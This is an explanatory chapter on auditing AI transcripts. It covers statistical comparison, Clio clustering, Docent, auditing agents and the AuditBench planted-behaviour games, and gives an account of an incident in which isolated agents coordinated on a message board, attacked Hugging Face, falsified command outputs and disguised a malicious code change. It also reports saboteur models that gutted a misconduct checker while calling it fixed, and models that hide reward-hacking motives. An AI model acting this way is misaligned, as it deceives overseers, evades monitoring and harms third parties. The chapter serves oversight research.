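An auditor has to define misconduct before a model can flag transcripts for it, but often the auditor doesn't know what to define. A new version of an agent may have developed a behaviour nobody has seen before, or thousands of accounts may be using a model in a way its developer never considered. The auditor then needs an overview of the whole collection, showing which patterns it contains, how common they are, and where to look more closely. The best way to produce this overview depends on whether the auditor has a second collection to compare with, a question to ask, or neither.

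### Finding what differs between two collections

If an agent has changed, the auditor can compare its new transcripts with its old ones. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, had language models look for statements that are true of more texts in one collection than in the other. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Split each collection in half. One half is for finding differences and the other for testing them.
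2. Give a model a few random texts from the first half of each collection, along with the purpose of the comparison, and ask for statements that are truer of collection A. Repeat with other texts until there are 60 statements.
3. Have a second model, the validator, judge whether each statement is true of each text in the first halves.
4. Discard every statement for which the difference could easily be due to chance (a p-value above 0.001).
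5. Have people judge the remaining statements on a sample of texts from the second halves.

If $T(h,x)$ is how certain the judges are, from 0 to 1, that statement $h$ is true of text $x$, the size of the difference is

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

For example, if a statement is clearly true of 19% of the texts in A and 7% of those in B, $V$ is 0.12.

The model needs to know the purpose of the comparison because the most obvious difference is often irrelevant. Zhong and colleagues built 300 pairs of text collections for which they knew the correct answer. In one pair, the texts in A were mostly about sport and in English, while those in B were mostly about art and in French. The stated goal was to find the difference in topic, so an answer about language counted as wrong. With GPT-4 proposing the statements, the system gave the right answer in 27%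 of cases. This fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the validator, which checks the statements against the texts, and 5% without either. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones would presumably do much better. Still, the validator more than tripled the accuracy, which suggests that an auditor should check a model's statements about what has changed before relying on them.

The system also found 3,296 differences in real collections, far more than Zhong and colleagues could check. They picked 21 that seemed useful and likely to hold up, and 13 did. One was that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. The validator put this difference at 38 percentage points, but people who judged held-out reviews put it at 16. The other four differences that the paper discusses in detail also shrank. One likely reason is that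 the validator used texts from the same halves that the statements came from. The validator's judgements also differed from people's, although both ranked the differences in roughly the same order (a correlation of 0.71). An auditor should therefore measure the size of a difference only on texts that weren't used to find it.

Some of the system's findings were paraphrases of each other, such as two statements about rude airline staff. An auditor who counted them separately would overstate how much had changed.

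### A worked example with ten statements

Suppose an auditor has 400 transcripts from each of two versions of a coding agent. A model reads 200 from each version and proposes ten statements that seem truer of the new version. A second model then checks every statement against the remaining 400 transcripts, which takes 4,000 judgements. A one-sided comparison of the two versions' proportions gives a p-value for each statement.

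| Statement about the transcript | New version (of 200) | Old version (of 200) | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits a test file | 38 | 14 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| The agent ends by announcing that all tests pass | 96 | 72 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| The agent repeats a failed command unchanged | 31 | 17 | 0.016 | 0.03 |
| The agent installs a package nobody asked for | 24 | 14 | 0.044 | 0.04 |
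| The agent adds comments to the code | 120 | 111 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Five other statements | | | above 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the first four statements would pass. But with ten statements and no real differences at all, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, and with 60 statements it is about 95%. Zhong and colleagues corrected for this in their final test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with a limit that depends on its rank:

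$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\, q$$

The auditor keeps every statement down to the last one that meets its limit. Here $m$ is 10, and $q$, the average share of false discoveries the auditor will accept, is 10%. The first three statements pass, and the one about packages narrowly fails.

The three that pass still need interpreting. The new version may report success more often because it succeeds more often, or because it has started to report success when it has failed. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but reading some of the 96 transcripts and rerunning the tests could.

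Rare behaviour doesn't show up in such a comparison. If the new version tried to sabotage its task in two of the 200 transcripts and the old version never did, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.25, and the auditor would discard the statement. Behaviour that would be serious even if it happened once needs a separate search that doesn't depend on a statistical difference.

### Grouping conversations without a question

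An auditor with only one collection can have a model sort it into groups and name them. Anthropic does this for conversations with its Claude models, using a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. Clio works in stages:

1. It records several attributes of each conversation. Software counts the simple ones, such as the number of turns. A model writes the others, such as a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
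2. An embedding model converts each summary into a vector, so that similar summaries have similar vectors. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the vectors into clusters, of which there may be thousands.
3. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a description.
4. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad categories at the top.
5. An analyst browses the hierarchy and can colour the clusters by another attribute, such as how often the model refused.

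For ordinary research, Clio also deletes clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can still be extracted from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Finally, a model reads the cluster summaries and removes those that contain private information.

To test how accurate this process is, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations from a known list of topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can recover the main topics of a collection. But a conversation written to fit a topic is easier to sort than a real one, which may change subject halfway through. The test is also a weak check on how Clio handles unusual conversations, because Clio could misplace them all and still score well if they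 were rare enough.

Clio costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations, and it can find misconduct that isn't visible in any single transcript. In one case, it produced a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them.

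Clustering can also reveal mistakes made by a model that flags transcripts. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the researchers examined the clusters where the measures differed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. An auditor could use the same comparison to find kinds of transcript that a flagging prompt handles badly.

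Clustering groups transcripts by what their summaries describe. If the summaries describe the user's request, a transcript in which an agent builds a website and deletes its logs will end up with other transcripts about websites. To study the agent's behaviour, the auditor should have the model summarise something like "what the agent did that the user had not asked for".

Even then, the summary will probably miss a single case. Suppose a cluster contains 500 transcripts and Claude names it after reading 50 of the summaries. A lone case of sabotage has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, and even if it is, a title that fits the other 49 summaries will not mention it. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that something is absent. They treat its output as leads for further investigation.

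Protecting privacy makes rare cases even harder to find. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar system, which groups about 4,000 summaries under about 70 headings and offers differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the output. This guarantee also limits how visible a single serious case can be. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it therefore switches off the minimum cluster size and the last privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. An outside auditor who receives only the privacy-protected version can't check a cluster against the conversations in it.

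### Searching agent runs with a question

Auditors often start with a vague question, such as why an agent keeps failing or whether it does anything irrelevant to its task. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Transluce for asking such questions about a whole collection of agent transcripts. According to Transluce's page about the tool, *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors*, Docent first turns the question into a precise definition by reading some of the transcripts, asking the user about ambiguous cases and suggesting new wording. A model then searches the transcripts for matches. The user can click on each match to see its source passage and an explanation of why it matched, and can plot how the number of matches varies between models or during training.

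The link to the passage matters because a claim such as "the agent often lacked the software it needed" may be a confabulation, and the auditor can check it by looking at the failed commands in the transcripts. *Introducing Docent* describes agents that tried to use packages that were not installed while working on InterCode, a set of coding tasks. When the researchers added the packages, the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved rose from 68.6% to 78%. This is better evidence than the passages alone because it shows that the missing packages were causing failures. In another transcript, GPT-4o repeatedly failed at a task and then began to write nonsense about "chestnut facts", which an auditor would be unlikely to think of searching for.

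Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents a framework that makes the steps of an analysis visible so that others can verify them. A plan is a sequence of database queries and reading steps, each with its inputs, prompts and outputs. In one example, a model reads each transcript separately and notes whether the agent tried to open a file that doesn't exist, and why. A second step groups these notes by cause. If a conclusion looks wrong, the auditor can find out whether the mistake came from the reading or the grouping.

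An assistant can also write the plan. One example in Transluce's *Docent Agent* is asking why a coding model does worse than its previous version. The assistant finds the tasks where scores fell, compares failed and successful runs of the same task, and checks whether the failures it identified explain the gap. Comparing runs of the same task removes many of the irrelevant differences that could mislead the method of Zhong and colleagues. The report cites every run behind each claim, but each step can cite only the items it received directly. If the last step received notes instead of transcripts, the auditor has to trace the claim to the note and then to the passage.

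Government evaluators use similar tools. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used transcript analysis to find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests of agents, and describes its experience in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

### What each level of summary loses

Tamkin and colleagues show how Clio summarised one real message from a public collection. The user wanted help with a particular function that was using too much of a graphics processor (GPU).

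| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Message | A question about GPU use when training a language model with a named function |
| Summary | A request for help in reducing GPU use when fine-tuning a large language model |
| Narrow cluster | "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation" |
| Broader cluster | "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models" |
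| Top category | "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" |

The summary leaves out the name of the function, and the narrow cluster leaves out the problem. The top category keeps almost no detail and also includes a conversation about which concepts are real in epistemology but not in metaphysics. None of the labels is false, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the missing detail.

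Information can be lost even earlier when agent transcripts are long, because they may not fit into a model's input. One solution is hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each part of a transcript and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes such an approach. If each level keeps a given kind of detail 80% of the time, three levels will keep it only about half the time. The losses are probably worst for misconduct spread over several parts. Suppose an agent reads a password in one part and uses it without permission 200 steps later. The summary of the earlier part may leave out the password because it did not yet seem important, and the later summary may then describe the unauthorised use as an ordinary login.

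The auditor can check for different losses at each level:

| Step | What it can lose or distort | Check |
|---|---|---|
| From transcript to note | Events that seemed unimportant, connections between distant parts, the agent's intentions | Read a few whole transcripts and compare them with their notes |
| From notes to clusters | Cases that fit no group, because the algorithm puts them in one anyway | Read the transcripts that fit their cluster least well |
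| From cluster to label | Minorities within the cluster | Count how many members the label fits |
| From labels to report | Whole clusters that the assistant left out | Go through the full list of clusters, including the small ones |

Citations make it much easier to catch claims with no evidence behind them. If 10% of the claims in a report are unsupported, an auditor who follows the citations of 30 random claims has a 96% chance of finding at least one. But citations don't show what a report omits, so to look for omissions the auditor has to read randomly chosen transcripts and check whether the report covers the important events in them.

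A citation can also lead to a passage that is misleading on its own. If an agent labels a harmful code change as routine maintenance, an auditor who reads only the label will think it supports the assistant's description of the change as harmless. The auditor needs to see the change itself and the agent's reasoning before making it.

### The Hugging Face investigation as an audit

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best-documented use of these methods on a real incident. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

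Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. Even if they had averaged only one million, one person reading full-time at the rate Steinhardt gives would have needed more than thirty years to read them all. The investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the material. They estimate the analysis used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free.

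The investigators did most of the work through twelve "sweeps" of the full collection of transcripts. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents without any clear benefit to the helper's own task. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another assistant then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a report for the investigators.

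The investigators also tested whether their collection was complete, which other auditors would do well to copy. On their second visit they had only about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI in a search for signs of the attack. They took 100 random messages from the board and had an assistant look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and the assistant could match only three of them to an agent. OpenAI later repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided a much larger set, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a second test of 100 messages, the assistant found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely agent for six more. Without the first test, the investigators might have described less than a third of the incident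 as if it were all of it.

They could also check some of the measurements. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so assistants estimated the times from clues in the text. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. There was no comparable record for checking claims about the agents' motives.

The counts depended heavily on definitions. In one sweep, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Another sweep returned ten cases of agents that considered alerting a human, of which three to six were real. Sweeps could also miss a behaviour altogether. The first sweep for deception did not detect that some agents had falsified the recorded output of their own commands. The investigators discovered this in follow-up work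 and added a sweep for it, which found 96 affected transcripts but still missed several cases. The falsified outputs they saw were small, obvious tests, but they show that an auditor can't always assume a transcript is accurate. Even a perfect summary of a falsified transcript would be wrong.

### Mistakes by the assistants that read the transcripts

The assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators had no time on the last visit to read and use much of it. They tried to check the findings by hand, but short excerpts from the board and from the agents' reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. They acknowledge that they had to rely largely on the assistants' judgement.

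The investigators did catch some errors, though not always quickly. One assistant left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts, which a test on held-out transcripts would probably have exposed. When the investigators asked an assistant to look through everything for interesting behaviour, many of its claims were wrong, but it also found some real conflicts between agents. It was useful because the investigators treated its claims as suggestions rather than findings.

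In the most worrying example, an agent submitted a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and described it as temporary diagnostics, apparently to make it look harmless. The assistant that wrote up the episode did not make it clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had another assistant review the episode, and its review was even less accurate. It suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

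Both accounts fit GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review, which is hard to detect by checking citations. The assistant's account of the malicious change could have cited the right passage and reported the facts correctly, yet still have misled the reader. Auditors could reduce the problem by having the assistant first state what the agent did and what the affected people had agreed to, without using the agent's own explanation.

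The method also offered no protection against dishonesty by the model reading the transcripts. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the activity, and had knowingly joined in unauthorised behaviour. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. A dishonest assistant could mislead them by citing only accurate passages and leaving out the worst ones.

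Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the assistants' errors. But the assistants made the audit possible, because no team of people could have done it in the time available. Some of its results, such as the scale of the activity on the board, are well supported. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less secure, because it assumes that the same model's sweeps missed few attempts.

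### Objections to the investigation

Critics thought the team was too small and its task too narrow. OpenAI had chosen the dates covered, and the agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. They could not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how training had produced the behaviour, and they had no access to the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. Some readers responded that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to look at more data. The extra data made the investigation more complete but did not widen its scope.

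Others doubted that the investigation was independent, because OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report and could refuse access next time. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of the models. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's limits also make the report harder to check. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, while the public version has only 30 direct quotations and paraphrases some of the rest.

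The strongest criticism was that GPT-5.6 Sol was used to investigate an incident in which it had taken part. Critics considered this unacceptable if models might really be colluding. Wijk and colleagues had already listed the problem as a limitation, but they do not make clear whether they could have used another developer's model. OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have avoided this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. If that model had reread even 100 of the transcripts, comparing the two models' accounts could have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol's were consistently milder.

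## Giving an agent a whole investigation

In the Hugging Face investigation, people decided what to look for and assistants did the reading. An auditor can also let an agent choose the questions, run the experiments and write the report. Such a report is hard to check, so researchers test these agents on models with planted behaviours.

### One investigation from first question to grade

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. An investigation of a model that is secretly hostile to AI regulation might go like this:

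1. The agent questions the target model, sets different system prompts and notes its observations in a research log.
2. It uses a tool, such as a list of the SAE features that are most active on 50 generic prompts.
3. Several of the features concern AI governance, so the agent adds "has unusual views on AI regulation" to its list of hypotheses.
4. It asks the target about an AI bill and about a similar law for another industry. If the target criticises only the AI bill, the agent keeps the hypothesis.
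5. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent has to reduce its list to ten predictions.
6. A grader model, which has the right answer, checks whether any of the ten describes the planted behaviour.

In a real audit, a person has to take the grader's place and decide which of the ten predictions to believe.

### A model that exploits its graders

Much of the evidence about auditing agents comes from a single planted-behaviour model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores its answers. If the reward model has a bias, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, the language model can learn to exploit it. Marks and colleagues trained a Claude model to look for such biases and hide that it was doing so.

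Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, like the one about chocolate, but another is an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal the reason. To win the game, an auditor who notices chocolate in a risotto recipe still has to find the motive behind all the odd behaviours.

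Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams of people played the game without knowing the answer, and three found the hidden objective. Access to the training data seems to have been crucial. Anthropic says the successful interpretability tools in its earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace an odd behaviour back to the data that caused it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a different game, about models that deliberately underperform, in which sending prompts and reading the answers was not enough to identify those models.

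Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, and a team can't repeat the investigation once it knows the answer. Researchers can run an agent from scratch as many times as they like, which is a large part of its appeal for testing tools.

### Single runs and pooled runs

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent found the same model's hidden objective in 13% of single runs. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

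The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. In one run, the interpretability tools suggested that the target recommends bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the target. Even a correct finding like this can distract the agent if it keeps collecting examples about water and never looks for what water and chocolate have in common. The agent also sometimes lost track of its work during long investigations, in ways that a person would not.

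The researchers therefore ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If single runs succeed 13% of the time and are independent, at least one run would succeed in 43% of sets of four and 75% of sets of ten. So pooling many runs did about as well as making four independent attempts and always picking out a correct answer when there was one. Either the runs tended to fail in the same way, or the combining agent sometimes passed over a correct answer.

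Anthropic built two other agents for narrower tasks. The first writes a test for a behaviour researchers specify, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The second holds hundreds of probing conversations with a target model. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

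### Agents with a natural language autoencoder

The interpretability tool that helped Anthropic's 2025 agent was an SAE whose training data included the documents about the fictional paper. The agents failed when the researchers used an SAE trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search the incriminating data. In a real audit, such data might be extremely rare, or the problem might not come from any specific data.

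They therefore repeated the game with an SAE and an NLA (the pair of models that turn an activation into text and back) trained only on generic data. The investigating agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had access to different combinations of conversation, the SAE, the NLA and training-data search.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asks for a recipe, gets one containing chocolate and applies the NLA to the response. Some explanations then describe the chocolate as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably improve the success rate in any combination of tools.

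NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. But when agents could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the fictional documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. These agents did better than those with all of the data. The agents seemed to assume that misalignment arises late in training, so they searched the later data whenever they had it. With only the early data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. An auditor could try to correct the preference for later data by telling the agent to search every stage.

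The NLA had some advantages, not all of which an auditor might have. Its training began from a copy of the target, as it would in a real audit, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional paper. More importantly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not the reward model. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would have to choose a layer without this guidance, or train several NLAs at considerable cost.

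The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases agents found. It mainly helped by connecting a bias the agent had already noticed to the motive behind it.

### What a success rate of 12% to 15% is worth

An agent that fails six times out of seven can still be very useful if its runs are cheap and somebody can check its findings. With 20 independent runs at 12% to 15% each, the chance of at least one success is between 92% and 96%. At 3% each, it is only 46%. Even at the higher rates, about 17 of the 20 reports would miss the motive, and some might propose a different motive that is equally plausible. The auditor needs a way to tell the right report from the others, for example by finding the documents or by predicting a bias that the agent had not yet tested.

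A failed run is almost no evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If an agent finds hidden objectives 13% of the time and never reports a false one, a run that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 47%. Twenty failed runs would lower it to about 6%, but only if the runs were independent and the model's objective were as easy to find as the planted one. The pooled result from 2025 casts doubt on whether runs are independent, and nobody knows how hard it would be to find an objective that wasn't planted.

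The result is evidence that agents can find a hidden motive without locating the data that caused it. But it covers only one motive in one small model, and Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment.

### Which tools helped on 56 models

A tool that works on one model with a planted behaviour may not work on others. AuditBench is a set of 56 models for testing tools more broadly. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and purely positive feedback for Anthropic researchers.

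The researchers trained half of the models on chat transcripts in which the model shows the behaviour, and the other half on documents describing fictional tests in which it had shown the behaviour. Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further to keep the secret. One method uses only examples of good answers, while a stronger one, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalises confessions. According to the announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues, KTO reduced the confession rate from about 9% to 1% for models trained on transcripts and from about 51% to 2% for those trained on documents.

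The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. It could always chat with the target. The table shows its average success rate with some of the additional tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text, outside the chat format, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, in many generated contexts | 53.2% |
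| Target continues an answer whose first words are fixed, for many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, but the agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each of the three best tools has a helper model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, then runs the target on all of them and returns the results. Without the helper, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat, so the agent evidently needed help using the methods as much as it needed the methods themselves.

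These gains depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Continuing plain text succeeded in 87% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training and in 83% with KTO, which implies an average of about 31% for models trained on transcripts. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it continues plain text. A model that picked up a bad habit during ordinary training may never have seen a document describing it, so the tool's best results may not carry over to such a model. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

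The tools that use the target's internals helped mainly with the easiest models. On document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on transcript-trained models with the same secrecy training, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

Some gains were much larger than the average. On one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAE features and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the prompt-generating tools did slightly better, with 15. However, this was one of the 12 models that the researchers had used to develop the tools. On the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped. But when the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked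 at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

### Good evidence that the agent doesn't use

Running the agent takes a lot of compute, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with tests that take less. In one, a model receives all of a tool's output in a single prompt and makes ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. In another, a model that has been told the hidden behaviour judges whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, and there are several possible reasons in its logs.

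The agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could set the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

Other tools drew the agent away from a better approach. Petri expands short instructions into long test conversations, and its standard instructions are largely about opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri still helped agents identify a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But successes fell from 60 to 37 on a model that withholds information to protect animals. Pushing the activations towards honesty hurt results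 more, because the altered model often admitted to faults it did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

In other cases, the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model with a planted behaviour cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The SAE results included a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but agents classified it as sycophancy.

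An auditor should therefore not choose an agent's tools based on the tools' own test scores. A person might make better use of the same output, since someone who reads about competition formats may well think to check for cheating. A more capable agent might too. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### Evidence that disappears from the report

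An agent can also find strong evidence and leave it out of its conclusions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a crashing program that checks AI outputs for misconduct, one of these models emptied the program's lists of suspicious phrases and reported that the program was fixed. The researchers then ran Petri on the three models and two harmless ones, with about 700 instructions and 2,100 transcripts per audit.

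Petri's overall report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, its summaries and scores of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but the final report did not include these findings. All five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, so a few cases of deliberate sabotage were overlooked among many cases of erratic behaviour.

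Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, classified all five models correctly within two hours without knowing beforehand which were saboteurs. He did so mostly by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The agent's flags were thus good suggestions for what to read, but its report would have been a poor basis for a verdict. The audit still missed a simple clue, which was that one of the saboteurs would continue the text "The next time I'm deployed," with a plan to sabotage Anthropic.

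The result is encouraging only for easy cases, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit and all of them sometimes sabotaged their work openly. But the harmless models made the task harder. If they had behaved as well as a released model, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify the saboteurs.

### Objections to the games

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, as the tests of activation oracles and NLAs suggested. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They used several training methods to guard against conclusions that hold for only one, and the large differences between those methods suggest that the precaution was necessary. Varying the training method doesn't solve the problem, though, because all 56 models learned a behaviour that somebody had described beforehand.

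The agents in AuditBench also have the unusual advantage of being told to identify a planted behaviour when every target has one. The success rates therefore don't show what an agent would report about a harmless model. An agent that always reported a problem would score no worse on this benchmark, but in a real audit its false alarms would waste the auditor's time. Treutlein and colleagues' test is more realistic in this respect because it includes two harmless models. Bowman gave each a probability below 50% of being a saboteur, although both showed some warning signs.

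Model graders may be too lenient. AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of the agent's ten predictions is right, even if the other nine are wrong. If a grader accepted an unrelated prediction 3% of the time, a run with ten unrelated predictions would succeed 26% of the time. To measure leniency, researchers could have agents investigate the original Llama model and have the grader compare their predictions with each of the 14 planted behaviours. Leniency raises every tool's success rate, so it matters less when comparing tools, unless one tool leads the agent to make vaguer predictions.

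Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a report to establish that the target knew its biases were a documented phenomenon, not just list some of them. Anthropic's earlier grader gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause about it. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader until it agreed with them, and then used it unchanged on every run. Keeping the grader fixed prevented them from altering the standard after seeing the results. Its agreement with the two researchers is weaker evidence that it is accurate, because they adjusted it to fit the same 22 reports. The new clause was also bound to help agents with an NLA the most, so it would be valuable to have people check the winning reports without knowing which tools each agent had.

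Finally, an agent may have learned about the game in training, in which case it could guess "reward-model bias" as soon as chocolate turns up in a recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original paper. Finding such a model gets harder with each new generation, especially since Anthropic released an open-source replication of the target in December 2025. The 2025 agents had a related problem, because their developers used the game both to improve them and to test them. The developers took measures against overfitting but warn that the results may still be unrepresentative. A better test for newer agents would use a newly planted behaviour that stays unpublished until the test is over.

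## Measuring whether a human audit gets faster and stays accurate

An assistant improves a human audit if it helps people reach the right conclusion sooner without making more mistakes. To test this, researchers have to give the same audit to people with and without the assistant, time them, and compare their conclusions with a known answer.

Measuring only how long an audit takes can be misleading. Suppose 100 people each audit a model without an assistant. After eight hours, 60 have found its planted behaviour, 10 have settled on a wrong answer and 30 are undecided. Another 100 people use an assistant, and after five hours 75 are right and 25 are wrong. The assistant saved three hours and added 15 correct conclusions, but it also added 15 wrong ones. A company deciding whether to release the model might prefer the slower audit. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time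 that AI saves, predicts that a reviewer who overrates an AI's work will check less of it and miss more errors, so an audit may be faster because the auditor trusts the assistant too much.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users of automated systems sometimes act on incorrect advice and sometimes overlook problems the system fails to flag. A trial therefore has to count both the false findings auditors accept and the real ones they miss.

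Scores for descriptions or auditing agents do not measure how fast or accurate a human audit is. A detection score measures how well a scorer model can use a description, and Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers commonly judge interpretability tools by how much they help an auditing agent. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a tool can reliably produce relevant evidence that is not enough to identify the behaviour. A person might use that evidence better than an agent does, or might be more easily persuaded by a fluently written mistake. The four human teams in Anthropic's auditing game were too few to settle this, and METR's investigators, who relied on model readers, had no unassisted team for comparison.

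### Critiques of summaries and code

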